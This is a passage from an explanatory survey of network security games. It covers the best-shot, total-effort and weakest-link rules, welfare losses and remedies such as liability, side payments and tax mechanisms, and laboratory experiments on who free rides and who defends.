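Measuring the price as a ratio of costs can be misleading. With ten players and protection that costs 1% of L, an informed expert's expected cost under the best-shot rule is 2% of an uninformed expert's, but if L is $100,000, both costs are less than a billionth of a cent. Grossklags and colleagues reject this measure for all three rules.

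Information is worth very little to the expert in a large best-shot network because the naive players protect so often. In the ten-player example, each naive player spends an average of $21,000 on protection, while the uninformed expert spends nothing and expects to lose about $1. The expert gains far more from understanding the game than from knowing the other players' risks.

### Do more experts make a network safer?

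An expert can rely on naive players only if some players are still naive. *Are Security Experts Useful?*, by Johnson and colleagues, allows any number of the players to be experts. Each expert knows its own expected loss and knows that the others' expected losses are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The ratio r is now the cost of protection divided by that maximum. The main analysis leaves out self-insurance.

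Under the best-shot rule, experts never protect if the network has at least one naive player. That player fails to protect with probability r, so even an expert with the highest possible loss expects to lose no more than protection would cost. With m experts among N players, the chance that the network is protected is

1 − r^(N−m)

If all N players are experts, nobody can rely on a naive player. Each expert then protects if its expected loss is at least r^(1/N) of the maximum. The chance that nobody protects is r, however many experts there are.

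Under the average version of the total-effort rule, an expert protects only if its expected loss is at least N times the cost of protection. Naive players still protect whenever their own expected loss exceeds the cost. Suppose six players have expected losses of up to $100,000 and protection costs $10,000. The model gives the following results, where the total cost is what all six players together spend on protection and expect to lose:

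| Experts among the six | Best shot: chance of protection | Best shot: total cost | Total effort: average protection | Total effort: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 100% | $54,000 | 90% | $79,500 |
| 2 | 99.99% | $36,000 | 73% | $117,000 |
| 4 | 99% | $20,100 | 57% | $154,500 |
| 5 | 90% | $34,500 | 48% | $173,250 |
| 6 | 90% | $39,600 | 40% | $192,000 |

For total effort, Johnson and colleagues list a single formula for any number of experts, which would give 40% protection in every row except the first. The formula is correct only when all six players are experts, so the table counts the remaining naive players separately.

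Johnson and colleagues conclude that adding selfish experts never makes the network safer, and both protection columns are consistent with this. But experts look better in the cost columns under the best-shot rule. Six naive players buy more than five defences on average when one would be enough. Replacing some of them with experts removes the duplicates, and the total cost is lowest with four experts. Under the total-effort rule, every defence helps all six players, so replacing naive players with experts makes the network less safe and more expensive.

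If the experts know everybody's expected losses, the best-shot network is protected whenever at least one player's expected loss exceeds the cost of protection. In the example, the network goes unprotected only one time in a million, regardless of the number of experts. Johnson and colleagues get this result by assuming that, if no naive player protects, the expert with the highest expected loss does. That expert is a natural choice, but any expert whose expected loss exceeds the cost could be the only defender in equilibrium, so the experts still have to agree on one. Under the total-effort rule, the extra information makes no difference.

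Cooperation helps under both rules. Six experts who share costs would protect the network whenever their combined expected losses exceeded the cost of protection. In the example, they would protect it more than 99.99% of the time under either rule.

The case against experts depends heavily on how naive players behave. In this model, they always buy protection when their own risk justifies it, but many real users neglect even basic precautions. If naive players never bought protection, a network without experts would have none. Under the best-shot rule, one expert would raise the chance of protection to 90%, and adding more selfish experts would not change it.

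## How much welfare is lost, and what can recover it

Each player in an equilibrium does the best it can for itself, but the group's total cost can still be far above the minimum. Under the network-wide best-shot rule, the total for N identical players can range from the minimum to N times the minimum, depending on the cost of defence and which equilibrium they reach.

### When one defence is worth buying

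One full defence costs b and protects everybody, while doing nothing costs the group N·pL. The social optimum is therefore one defender if b is below N·pL and none if b is above it. A self-interested firm defends only if b is below pL.

If b is below pL, every equilibrium with one defender is optimal. If b is between pL and N·pL, nobody defends, although the group would gain if one member did. For ten firms that each expect to lose $50,000, this range runs from $50,000 to $500,000. The waste is greatest at the bottom of the range. When the price of defence rises from just below $50,000 to just above it, the total cost jumps from about $50,000 to $500,000.

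The mixed equilibrium is also wasteful. Each player expects to pay b, so the group expects to pay N·b, N times the optimum. With b = $20,000, the ten firms expect to pay $200,000. Only about $19,400 goes to defence, slightly less than the optimum requires. But the firms choose independently, so sometimes two or three defend, and 36% of the time none do. Expected losses make up the other $180,600.

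The other rules fail at different prices. Under the average version of the total-effort rule, all ten firms should protect if b is below pL, but each does so only if b is below pL/N. Under the weakest-link rule, the optimum is the same, but no firm gains from being the only one to defend, so it is always an equilibrium for nobody to defend. The table gives the total cost in the worst equilibrium of each kind, divided by the cost at the optimum, for ten firms that cannot insure:

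| Cost of a full defence | Best shot, pure | Best shot, mixed | Total effort (average version) | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 16.7 |
| $20,000 | 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $100,000 | 5 | no such equilibrium | 1 | 1 |
| $600,000 | 1 | no such equilibrium | 1 | 1 |

A single defender is optimal here only because effort cannot exceed 1. In Varian's model, a lone defender can choose any amount of effort, and it chooses too little because it ignores the system's value to the other agent. At the optimum, the agent with the lowest unit cost supplies all the effort. For the two firms with values of 8 and 10 and unit costs of 1, the optimal total effort is ln 18, or 2.89, which leaves a 5.6% chance of failure. Expected losses and spending then total 3.89, compared with 4.10 if B defends alone and 4.33 if A does.

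Varian gives the total-effort and best-shot rules the same private outcome, but the best-shot rule can waste much more. If A's value is 3.03, the lowest at which B will leave the defence to A, the equilibrium in which A defends costs 52% more than the optimum. Under the total-effort rule, B would defend instead, and the cost would be 1% above the optimum.

Varian also points out that the agent with the higher cost of effort may do the work. Suppose A values the system at 8 and pays 1 per unit of effort, while B values it at 20 and pays 2. Under the total-effort rule, B supplies all the effort because its benefit-cost ratio is higher (10, compared with 8 for A), even though each unit costs B twice what it would cost A.

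### Self-insurance and the case for coordination

Self-insurance gives a planner a third option. One full defence costs b, insuring everyone costs N·c, and doing nothing costs N·pL. When c is below pL, Grossklags and colleagues find that one full defender is best if b is below N·c. For the ten firms with c = $30,000, a defence is worth buying at any price up to $300,000.

A firm deciding alone compares the cost of defending, b, with its own cost of self-insurance, c, not with the group's cost, N·c. At the earlier price of b = $40,000, the option to insure leaves the network without a defender, and the ten firms pay 7.5 times the optimal total. If b is $100,000, no firm defends with or without that option, and self-insurance cuts the total cost from $500,000 to $300,000. In pure equilibria, the option to insure makes the group worse off when b is between c and pL, and can make it better off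 only when b is above pL.

Grossklags and colleagues conclude that, of the three classical games, best shot "can benefit the most from a guiding hand". They had found no equilibrium in which anyone protects, so they compared the optimum with a network that had no defender. Counting the equilibria with one defender changes the comparison. This is how much a planner could save the ten firms:

| Cost of a full defence | Best shot, pure equilibrium | Total effort (average version) |
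|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | $0 | $240,000 |
| $20,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| $40,000 | $260,000 | $0 |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

The weakest-link game has the same figures as the total-effort game if the firms start from its worst equilibrium. If the best-shot firms gamble, a planner could save them $54,000 in the first row and $180,000 in the second. So the claim holds when defence costs more than self-insurance, and sometimes when firms cannot agree on a defender, but not in general.

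The planner only has to name a defender when b is below c, but has to pay or compel one when b is above c. Ordering everybody to defend, which is the right policy under total effort at $20,000, would cost ten times as much as necessary under best shot. Grossklags and colleagues warn that such a policy wastes resources and that employees may come to ignore it.

### A limit on the damage under total effort

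Jiang, Anantharam and Walrand (2011), in *How bad are selfish investments in network security?*, bounded the price of anarchy for a weighted-sum version of the total-effort rule, in which some players matter more than others. Player k's weight for player i is how much a dollar spent by k reduces i's expected loss, relative to a dollar spent by i. Player k's importance to the group is the sum of k's weights for all the other players, plus 1 for k itself. The price of anarchy is at most Q, the importance of the most important player.

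The proof compares the equilibrium with the optimum. Let F be the players' total expected loss and X their total spending, with subscripts E for equilibrium and O for optimum.

1. In equilibrium, another dollar from player i would reduce its own loss by at most a dollar, since otherwise it would spend that dollar. Another dollar from player k therefore reduces the group's losses by at most k's importance, and so by at most Q.
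2. For a player that spends anything, the last dollar reduces its own loss by exactly a dollar, so it reduces the group's losses by at least that much.
3. Suppose every dollar kept having the effect it has at the equilibrium. Removing all the equilibrium spending would raise losses by at least X_E, and adding the optimal spending would lower them by at most Q·X_O. Because effort has diminishing returns, the true losses at the optimum cannot be lower than this straight-line estimate.

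Therefore

F_O ≥ F_E + X_E − Q·X_O

and moving the last term to the other side gives

F_E + X_E ≤ F_O + Q·X_O ≤ Q·(F_O + X_O)

The total cost in equilibrium is at most Q times the total cost at the optimum. In Jiang and colleagues' example, the most important user's weights for the others add up to 2.2, so Q is 3.2. If all N users are equally important to one another, Q is N.

Some networks come close to that limit. Under the average version, with b = $5,100, none of the ten firms protects, because each would save only $5,000. Together they lose $500,000, although protecting all ten would cost $51,000, so the ratio is 9.8. With Varian's example function and a value of 10 for every player, the ratio for ten players is only 2.2, compared with 1.08 for two and 12.9 for a hundred. The ratio rises with the number of players because total effort in equilibrium stays at 2.30, while the optimal total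 grows as more players benefit.

### Why best shot needs a different argument

The third step requires losses to be convex, which means that the loss halfway between two sets of choices is never more than the average of the losses at those two sets. The best-shot rule breaks this condition. If A defends fully and B does nothing, neither firm has any risk, and the same is true if they swap roles. At the halfway point between these two cases, each firm makes half of the full effort and the risk is one half, which is more than the average of zero.

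The loss also changes abruptly as effort changes. While A defends, a small effort by B achieves nothing, so extrapolating in a straight line from that effort can give a badly wrong estimate of what B could achieve by defending in A's place.

Total cost in an equilibrium of the network-wide best-shot game is still at most N times the optimum if all players face the same unit cost of effort, but for a simpler reason. Any player could supply all of the optimal effort alone. No player gains by doing this in equilibrium, so each player's cost is at most its expected loss at the optimum plus the full cost of that effort. Adding this up over N players gives at most the optimal losses plus N times the optimal spending, which is no more than N times the optimal total. The bound also holds for mixed equilibria, and the one in which all N players randomise reaches it exactly.

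If defence costs differ between players, the number of players does not limit the welfare loss. Suppose A's cost ratio is 0.9 and B's is 0.009. A defending alone is an equilibrium, and it costs the pair 100 times as much as B defending alone.

### How a new link can hurt

In the neighbour-only game with k below 1, the social optimum is a minimum dominating set, the smallest set of defenders that leaves every other node with a defending neighbour. Hirvonen and colleagues note that every maximal independent set is a dominating set, but not the other way round. The optimum may therefore need two adjacent nodes to defend, which cannot happen in a pure equilibrium.

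Suppose two separate stars each have a hub and three outer nodes. If both hubs defend, all eight nodes are safe, and at $30,000 per defence the total cost is $60,000. If the two hubs are then linked, each has a defending neighbour, and whichever responds first stops defending. Its three outer nodes lose their only protection, so all three start to defend. The network now has four defenders instead of two, and the same safety costs $120,000.

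The hub that stopped defending saved $30,000 but cost its outer nodes a total of $90,000. The joined network has three pure equilibria, and none is better than this one. Two have four defenders, and in the third all six outer nodes defend. The optimum is still for both hubs to defend, so the best equilibrium costs twice as much as the optimum and the worst costs three times as much.

Bramoullé and Kranton found the same effect when neighbours' efforts add up. A new link gives players access to more of the good but weakens their incentive to contribute, so a network with "holes" can have higher welfare. Not every link is harmful. Of the 16 possible links between the two stars, only the one between the hubs upsets the equilibrium in which both hubs defend, because it alone connects two defenders.

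The size of the price of anarchy on a network depends heavily on how it is measured. In the family of networks where the best equilibrium has 1 in d + 1 nodes defending and the worst has half of them, the worst costs (d + 1)/2 times as much, or 50.5 times if each node has 100 neighbours. Hirvonen and colleagues divide payoffs instead, giving every safe node a benefit of 1:

(1 − k/(d + 1)) / (1 − k/2)

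For d = 100 and k = 0.6, the payoff ratio is only 1.42, and it is always below 2. The cost ratio measures wasted spending better, while the payoff ratio shows how much that waste matters compared with the value of being safe.

Hirvonen and colleagues also compare turn-taking with the best possible method when information has time to travel only a short distance through the network. For the same d and k, taking turns from a random start gives players an average payoff within about 3% of that method's. Any quick, local method of choosing defenders would therefore leave much of the gap between equilibrium and optimum in these networks.

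### Fines and liability

Varian's remedy is to make the agent with the lowest cost of effort bear everybody's losses. If the system fails, that agent pays a fine equal to the others' losses. In an example where A's value is 8, B's is 10, and their unit costs are the same, either could be chosen. With a fine of 8, B has 18 at stake and wants to supply 2.89, the optimal amount. Under the total-effort rule, this is the only equilibrium.

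Under the best-shot rule, the fine may not induce B to defend. Suppose A already supplies 2.08, which leaves a 12.5% chance of failure. B would lose 18 in a failure, including the fine, so its expected loss is 18 × 0.125 = 2.25. Taking over would require 2.89 in effort and leave an expected loss of 1, for a total of 3.89. B would rather risk the fine, so A defending alone remains an equilibrium.

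Paying the fine to A, which lawyers call strict liability, removes this equilibrium. A now receives 8 if the system fails, which fully covers its loss, so it has no reason to defend. B must then supply the protection itself, and it chooses 2.89. Varian shows that strict liability also works under total effort, where paying A makes no difference because A would free ride anyway, but that it generally fails under the weakest-link rule, where both agents have to make an effort.

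Varian notes that overly generous compensation may lead an agent to try to become a victim, and that every system failure could attract many plaintiffs. A negligence rule avoids some of these problems by making an agent liable only if its effort falls below a set standard. A court that required an effort of 2.89 from B and none from A would also be choosing B as the defender.

A fine works more simply when b lies between pL and N·pL. If one of the ten firms had to cover all the others' losses, it would have $500,000 at stake, so it would buy a defence for $100,000. No other firm would buy one at that price, so it would be clear who should act. But the authorities need to know which firm can defend at the lowest cost.

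### Paying or appointing a defender

The firms could also pay one of the group to defend. At b = $100,000, defending saves that firm $50,000 of its own losses, so the other nine would need to offer it just over $50,000 in total, or about $5,600 each. Each of the nine would avoid a $50,000 loss but would prefer the other eight to pay, so raising the money runs into the same free-riding problem. Grossklags and colleagues suggest that side payments could stabilise the best-shot game in small groups but would be harder to arrange in large ones.

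When b is below pL, no money is necessary, because a firm that everyone expects to defend does best by defending. In their paper on unequal players, Grossklags and colleagues cite experiments by Brandts and MacLeod in which players might follow an outsider's recommendation when it was in their own interest. The source of the advice matters, since customers may take a security company's recommendation for an advertisement.

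The same paper discusses default settings, which few users change. Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 with its firewall off, then turned it on by default after the Blaster worm. A protective default suits the total-effort and weakest-link rules, where everyone's defence counts. Under best shot, it would give all N users a defence when one is enough, which makes sense only if each defence costs very little.

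Dall'Asta and colleagues point out that a planner can permanently move a star network to its cheaper equilibrium by temporarily paying the hub to defend itself. The two joined stars need permanent payments, because an unpaid hub would stop defending itself as long as the other hub defended. The outer nodes could afford these payments. If three nodes each pay their hub a little over $10,000, they cover its $30,000 defence, and each saves almost $20,000 compared with buying its own.

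Dall'Asta and colleagues also remark that a planner who could redesign the network cheaply would only need to make it resemble a star. In the joined stars, the link between the hubs can double the number of defenders, and cutting it restores the equilibrium with two. If the planner instead kept that link and also connected the first hub to the second star's three outer nodes, that hub could protect the whole network alone. The equilibrium in which all six outer nodes defend would survive, though, so the planner might still have to pay the hub to start defending.

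### Announcing that one will not defend

A firm can influence the others without paying them if it can make a binding announcement. Grossklags and colleagues point out that, under the best-shot rule, a firm that announces it will not defend can lead another to do so, provided that the other firm's cost of protection is below its expected loss. With two firms, the first to commit to not defending free rides on the other's protection.

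With more firms, one message does little. Suppose the ten firms are in the mixed equilibrium with b = $20,000, and that those who make no announcement continue to randomise:

| Firms that rule themselves out | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 |
| 1 | about $198,000 |
| 8 | $104,000 |
| 9 | $20,000 |

Every firm wants to be among the first nine to commit, and if all ten commit at once, nobody can defend. The announcements move the coordination problem to an earlier stage, where it is easier to solve only if the firms make them one at a time.

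The same message has no effect under the average version of the total-effort rule if players cannot insure, because each player's effort saves that player pL/N whatever the others do. In Varian's sum version, the message is harmful because B can commit to supplying nothing and leave A to defend at a lower level.

Conditional promises are more useful in total-effort games than in best-shot games, where even a second promise to protect would be wasted. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of a player that offers to protect if another does the same. In a pact of m firms among the ten, each member pays $20,000 and saves m × $5,000, so any pact of five or more makes its members better off than if nobody protected.

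### What no system of taxes can guarantee

These remedies all leave open whether players would agree to take part. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, consider schemes that tax some players and reward others. They prove that no such scheme can guarantee all three of the following in every security game: players reach the social optimum, the scheme needs no outside money, and every player prefers joining to staying out.

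A planner can't threaten to cut off players who refuse to pay, as it could with most goods, because players who leave still benefit from the protection that the others provide. When a player leaves, the remaining players choose what is best for themselves, and the player who left responds to that choice. Naghizadeh and Liu call the result the exit equilibrium. A player will accept a tax only if it would be no better off in that equilibrium.

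The first counterexample is a star under the sum version of total effort, with a hub and six outer nodes. It uses Varian's function, with a value of 10 for each node and a unit cost of 1. At the optimum, the hub alone supplies ln 70, or 4.25, and its total cost, including its remaining expected loss, is 4.39. If it left the scheme, it could supply 2.30 for itself at a total cost of 3.30, so the scheme must pay it at least 1.09 to stay. An outer node that left would still get most of the hub's protection, and its expected loss would rise only from 0.143 to 0.167, so it will pay at most 0.024 to stay. The six outer nodes can therefore contribute only 0.14 together, which leaves a shortfall of 0.95.

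With this function, a star of N nodes has a shortfall of ln N − 1, which is positive whenever N is at least 3. If the hub left, the star could also reach its other equilibrium, in which all the outer nodes defend. The hub would then be safe at almost no cost, so the scheme would have to pay it even more to stay. The second counterexample uses a smoothed version of the weakest-link rule, and there the budget falls short once the group is large enough.

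Naghizadeh and Liu assume smooth, convex losses, so their model does not cover best-shot games, but the same calculation shows a similar problem in those games. Suppose ten firms face a defence that costs $100,000, and one of them refuses to join. The other nine still have $450,000 at stake, so they buy the defence anyway and the tenth firm gets it free. Every firm can reason this way, so none will contribute, and somebody outside the group has to provide the whole $100,000.

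The problem disappears if the defence costs between $450,000 and $500,000. If one firm left, the other nine would not buy the defence at that price, so the firm that left would lose its protection. Each firm is therefore willing to pay up to $50,000, and together they can cover the cost. This means voluntary funding is possible only when the defence is barely worth buying.

If b is only $20,000, the result depends on who would defend after a firm left. If the other nine would appoint one of themselves, the firm that left would pay nothing, so no firm would contribute. If they would leave defence to the firm that left, it would have to pay $20,000 to defend itself, so it would accept any smaller charge for staying in.

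Naghizadeh and Liu find the same dependence on the exit equilibrium in two standard schemes. The Pivotal mechanism charges or rewards each player according to how its participation changes the others' costs. Everyone is willing to join, but the scheme may run a deficit. The Externality mechanism lets players propose investments and prices for the whole group. Its taxes always add up to zero, but some players may prefer to leave.

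Both schemes can meet all three goals when players depend mainly on one another. Suppose three firms each have 100 at stake, and a firm's own effort protects it only half as much as an equal effort by either of the others. If all three cooperate, each firm's effort and expected losses total 2.6. For a firm that left, the total would be 9.8 if the other two then stopped defending, but only 0.13 if they continued. Both outcomes are equilibria, and Naghizadeh and Liu suggest that players in a repeated game could meet all three goals by punishing anyone who leaves with the equilibrium that is worse for the leaver.

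## How people play best-shot games in experiments

The predictions so far assume that players work out their best responses and care only about their own payoffs. Economists have tested these assumptions by paying people to play small best-shot games. Subjects who moved first and knew the other player's payoffs soon learned to free ride. On small networks, the players with the fewest links usually defended, and groups tended to have more defenders than they needed.

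### Who pays when one player moves first

People free ride on public goods far less than traditional theory predicts. One possible reason is that contributions do not always add up, so Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested Hirshleifer's prediction that free riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. When players moved in sequence, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for the summation, weakest-link and best-shot rules. When players chose simultaneously, they moved only part of the way towards the theoretical ideal.

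In the best-shot version, player 1 chooses how many units to supply, and player 2 sees that number before choosing. Each unit costs its supplier $0.82, and only the larger contribution counts. The first unit is worth $1.00 to each player, the second $0.95, the third $0.90 and so on:

| Larger contribution | Profit of a player who supplies it | Profit of a player who supplies nothing |
|---|---|---|
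| 1 unit | $0.18 | $1.00 |
| 2 units | $0.31 | $1.95 |
| 3 units | $0.39 | $2.85 |
| 4 units | $0.42 | $3.70 |
| 5 units | $0.40 | $4.50 |
| 12 units | −$1.14 | $8.70 |

A player who supplies the good alone earns the most, $0.42, by supplying four units. If player 1 supplies nothing, player 2 does better to supply four units than to refuse and earn nothing. Player 1 should expect this and free ride, earning $3.70. This outcome is the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player expects the other to make the best choice available when their turn comes. In another Nash equilibrium, player 1 supplies the four units, but this depends on player 1 believing that player 2 would refuse. The pair would earn the most with 12 units, $7.56 in total instead of $4.12, but the supplier would lose money.

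The economist David Levine writes in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* that Harrison and Hirshleifer's subjects played more or less as predicted. They did not know each other's payoffs, but they alternated between moving first and second, so they could work out that both roles had the same payoff table. Alternating also made the game fairer, since a player who free rode in half the rounds and paid in the other half would average $2.06 per round.

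In *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, Prasnikar and Roth (1992) kept each subject in the same role for ten rounds, with a different opponent each time. If all ten rounds ended in equilibrium, a first mover would earn $37.00 and a second mover $4.20. Subjects in one condition knew that both players had the same payoff schedule, while those in the other knew only their own.

With full information, the first mover never contributed in the last eight rounds. With partial information, one player usually supplied four units and the other none, but the first mover supplied them in over half of these matches. *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) reports that the predicted outcome was still the most common one by the tenth round in both conditions. The two accounts are compatible if many first movers with partial information stopped contributing only late in the experiment.

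First movers had little chance to learn sooner that they could supply nothing. As *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* points out, a first mover who supplies four units sees the second player supply nothing, and never finds out that the second player would otherwise have supplied them. Similarly, a firm that has always defended a shared network sees that its partners do not defend it, but cannot tell whether they would if it stopped.

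### Why fairness did not prevent free riding

People refuse unequal outcomes in another game, the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so the proposer should keep almost everything. But in the tenth round of an American experiment with $10 to divide, 13 of 27 proposers offered half, and no responder refused that offer. Responders refused 3 of the 11 offers between $4.00 and $4.75.

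These refusals made uneven offers less profitable than even ones. A proposer who offered $4 could keep $6, but with a 27% chance of refusal, that offer earned about $4.40 on average, less than the $5 from an even split. In the best-shot game, supplying nothing earns the first mover more on average than supplying four units, even if most second movers refuse, as long as more than 11% of them respond with four units.

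Second movers could also punish first movers cheaply. Supplying three units instead of four would have cost them 3 cents and the first mover 85 cents. Yet four units was still the most common response in the tenth round. One possible reason is that no equal outcome would earn the second mover more. Profits are equal only if both players supply the same amount, and they can then earn at most $0.42 each, which a second mover already gets by paying for everything.

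A first mover who feels guilty can do little about it. If player 1 supplies one unit as a gesture, player 2 does best by supplying nothing, so the supply falls from four units to one and player 1's profit falls from $3.70 to $0.18. In network security, a firm that installs a weak defence to show goodwill might remove its partner's reason to install a strong one.

Under the total-effort rule, even a small contribution adds to the total, and fairness affects play more than it does under the best-shot rule. This is why moving first brought no advantage in the experiment by Gächter and colleagues. Some second movers punished a low first contribution by giving less than their own best response, so first movers gave more.

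*A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) explains behaviour in both the ultimatum game and a simplified best-shot game by proposing that people reward kind actions and punish unkind ones, judging them by their intentions as well as their consequences. An ultimatum proposer who keeps $8 could have offered an even split. In the best-shot game, a first mover who supplies nothing has only declined to be the player who gets $0.42, and second movers may find that easier to forgive.

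Roth and Erev reproduce the difference between the best-shot and ultimatum games without assuming that players care about fairness. In their basic model, each time a choice earns money, the player becomes more likely to repeat it, in proportion to the amount. Free riding earns $3.70 and paying earns $0.42, so free riding is reinforced almost nine times as much. Simulated players soon reach the predicted outcome in the best-shot game from a wide range of starting points, but not in the ultimatum game.

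Carpenter's *Information, fairness, and reciprocity in the best shot game* (2002) considers these influences together. They are hard to separate because a second mover who does not know the first mover's payoffs cannot tell how unequal the outcome is. But Prasnikar and Roth's results suggest that fear of punishment was not the main reason first movers contributed, since they contributed more often in the partial-information condition, where second movers had less reason to feel cheated.

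### Five players on a network

In *Experimental Games on Networks* (2014), Charness, Feri and colleagues tested the neighbour-only game with all-or-nothing effort. Players received 100 points if they or a neighbour acted, and acting cost 50 points, so k was 0.5. Of the 240 students in this experiment at the University of Innsbruck, 120 played the best-shot game. The rest played a game in which acting becomes more worthwhile when neighbours act.

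Subjects played in groups of five on one of three networks. The first was a line, with A linked to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. The second added a link between B and D, and the third kept that link but removed the one between C and D. The software drew a new network, new groups and new positions in each of 40 rounds, so subjects could not build relationships with particular neighbours.

In one condition, 40 students saw the whole network and their own position in it. Each network had at least three pure equilibria, some with two defenders and some with three. In every network, the students settled on the same equilibrium, in which A, C and E defended while B and D relied on them. Individual choices matched this equilibrium 87.6% of the time.

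All five players made the matching choice in 52.5% of cases, compared with about 3% expected from coin tosses. The figure rose from 36.9% in the first 20 rounds to 68.1% in the last 20. Most failures involved C. On the line, C defended only 53% of the time in the first half of the experiment and 81% in the second. A and E nearly always defended. B and D rarely did, so C was usually unprotected when it didn't defend.

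The number of links doesn't fully explain who defended. On the line, B, C and D have two links each, but B and D free rode while C usually defended. B and D are each linked to an end node, which has no other neighbour to rely on, whereas C's neighbours each have one other neighbour to rely on.

The group earns 350 points in this equilibrium. It would earn 400 if only B and E defended, which could protect all five players on any of the three networks. Charness and colleagues suggest that the students preferred an outcome in which mistakes do less damage. If A stops defending while C and E continue, only A loses its protection. If B stops when only B and E are defending, A, B and C all lose theirs. Boncinelli and Pin's theory of random mistakes also favors the equilibrium the students chose, if nearly all mistakes are defenders failing to defend.

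The way the researchers drew the networks may also have affected the students' choices. The third network has another equilibrium with three defenders, A, C and D, which the students hardly ever played. Charness and colleagues note that the picture places A, C and E symmetrically, so a taste for symmetry could have helped the students coordinate. The operators of a real network do not have such a picture to guide them.

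### When players know only their number of links

In two other conditions, with 40 students each, players knew only how many links they had and how likely each network was. The network with the extra link had a probability of 20% in one condition and 80% in the other, and the remaining two networks were equally likely. Theory then predicts one equilibrium in which all players with the same number of links behave alike. One-link players should always defend and three-link players never should, while two-link players should defend only in the 80% condition.

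This is because a two-link player in that condition is probably C on the network with the extra link, where both neighbours have three links and will free ride. In the 20% condition, a two-link player is more likely to be on the line, where two of the three two-link positions are next to an end node.

The last column of this table estimates how many points a player would lose on average by making the wrong choice, if the others acted as often as the students actually did:

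| Chance of the network with the extra link | Links | Prediction | Share who defended | Cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | Defend | 95% | 35 |
| 20% | 2 | Free ride | 28% | 25 |
| 20% | 3 | Free ride | 1% | 48 |
| 80% | 1 | Defend | 93% | 33 |
| 80% | 2 | Defend | 60% | 6 |
| 80% | 3 | Free ride | 10% | 48 |

Free riding therefore increased with the number of links, as Galeotti and colleagues predict. The two-link players were furthest from the prediction, but they had the least to lose, especially in the 80% condition. Their choices in that condition moved towards the prediction as the experiment went on.

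Following the theory did not guarantee good protection. If everyone on the line had followed the prediction in the 20% condition, only A and E would have defended, and C would have had no protection. In the 80% condition, all five would have defended. These choices would have been sensible for the network the players were probably on, but they were actually on a different one.

### When neighbours' investments add up

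Coordination was much rarer in an experiment on the sum version of the total-effort rule. Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2011), in *Network Structure and Strategic Investments*, tested Bramoullé and Kranton's model with 300 students at Utrecht University, in fixed groups of four. Each player could invest from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A player whose neighbours invested nothing did best by investing 1. The groups played 20 rounds on each network, and everybody saw all investments and payoffs after every round.

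After five practice rounds, only 2.4% of decisions were part of an exact equilibrium, or 5.4% allowing errors of up to 0.1. Players were more successful at adjusting to their own neighbours. Of all decisions, 17% were exact best responses to the neighbours' current investments, and 31% were within 0.1 of one.

Groups that did reach an equilibrium rarely stayed there. Rosenkranz and Weitzel counted an equilibrium as settled if it lasted at least three rounds. Settled exact equilibria accounted for only 27 of 3,360 group rounds, and all of them were stable in Bramoullé and Kranton's sense, with at least two defending neighbours for every free rider. On the star network, groups sometimes reached the equilibrium in which all three outer nodes invest, but never the one in which only the hub invests. The hub-only equilibrium would have given the group a higher total payoff.

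Better-connected players invested less and earned more:

| Network | Position | Average investment | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Outer nodes, one link | 0.56 | 24.0 |
| | Hub, three links | 0.34 | 65.5 |
| Line | Ends, one link | 0.51 | 25.3 |
| | Middle nodes, two links | 0.39 | 43.0 |
| Square with one diagonal | Two links | 0.37 | 32.5 |
| | Three links | 0.30 | 47.4 |

The hubs invested more than the theory predicts. A hub received an average total of 1.68 from its three neighbours, well above its target of 1, and still added 0.34. An outer node and its hub together invested 0.90, slightly less than the outer node needed. Across all six networks, payoffs were 12% below those of the best equilibrium.

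Some of the investment was probably an attempt to cooperate. When all four players were linked to one another, average payoffs began above 50 points, higher than the average of 41 that every equilibrium gives, but were below 35 by the last round. Attitudes to risk seem to have mattered little. Rosenkranz and Weitzel measured them with a lottery and a questionnaire and found no effect on investment, and Charness and colleagues found almost none.

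The Innsbruck students had two options each and the Utrecht students had 101, so an exact equilibrium was much harder to reach in Utrecht. The results therefore don't show that the best-shot rule makes coordination 20 times easier. A fair comparison would need the same choices, networks and matching under both rules.

### From students to network operators

The pattern of who defends seems more likely to carry over to real networks than the success rates. A node with one link has little choice about whom to rely on, whether a student or a company controls it. But the best-shot experiment on networks used at most five players. Charness and colleagues used groups of 20 only for the game in which acting is more worthwhile when neighbours act. If ten separate groups of five each succeeded 68% of the time, as the best-shot groups did in the last 20 rounds, all ten would succeed together 2% of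 the time.

Perfect coordination may be too strict a test for a large network, where the number of unprotected nodes matters more. Experiments on the volunteer's dilemma, which has no network, give some reason for optimism because they do not support the prediction that larger groups fail more often.

The players on these networks also had identical costs, whereas firms' costs differ. This difference could help firms agree on a defender, as it seemed to help the players in Diekmann's two-player experiment.

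Coordination could be harder for firms because they rarely know how much their partners would lose in an attack. Prasnikar and Roth's partial-information condition may therefore be the better guide to who pays. In that condition, the first mover often paid, at least until it gained some experience.

A company could take years to gain that experience. In the Innsbruck experiment, a player with no protection received zero points in the same round and could then choose again. If the chance of an attack is 10% a year, an undefended company with no defended neighbour has a 59% chance of going five years without an attack and seeing no sign that it is unprotected.

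## Censorship-resistant networks, where one surviving copy is enough

Grossklags and colleagues, like Pal and Hui, give censorship-resistant networks as a real example of a best-shot game. Such a network keeps a document on many computers, or passes traffic through many, so that people can still reach what a censor wants to suppress after some computers fail. A document stays available as long as one copy survives. But the best-shot rule is the stronger claim that the document is only as safe as its best-defended copy, which is true only if the copies tend to fail together.

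### Removing a document and slowing it down

Suppose ten computers each send out the same file at one megabyte per second. If a censor disables nine of them, the file is still available, but a download that drew on all ten now takes ten times as long. The censor has to disable every computer to remove it, so the file's survival depends on the best-defended one. Download speed depends on the average defence, because each computer disabled slows the download.

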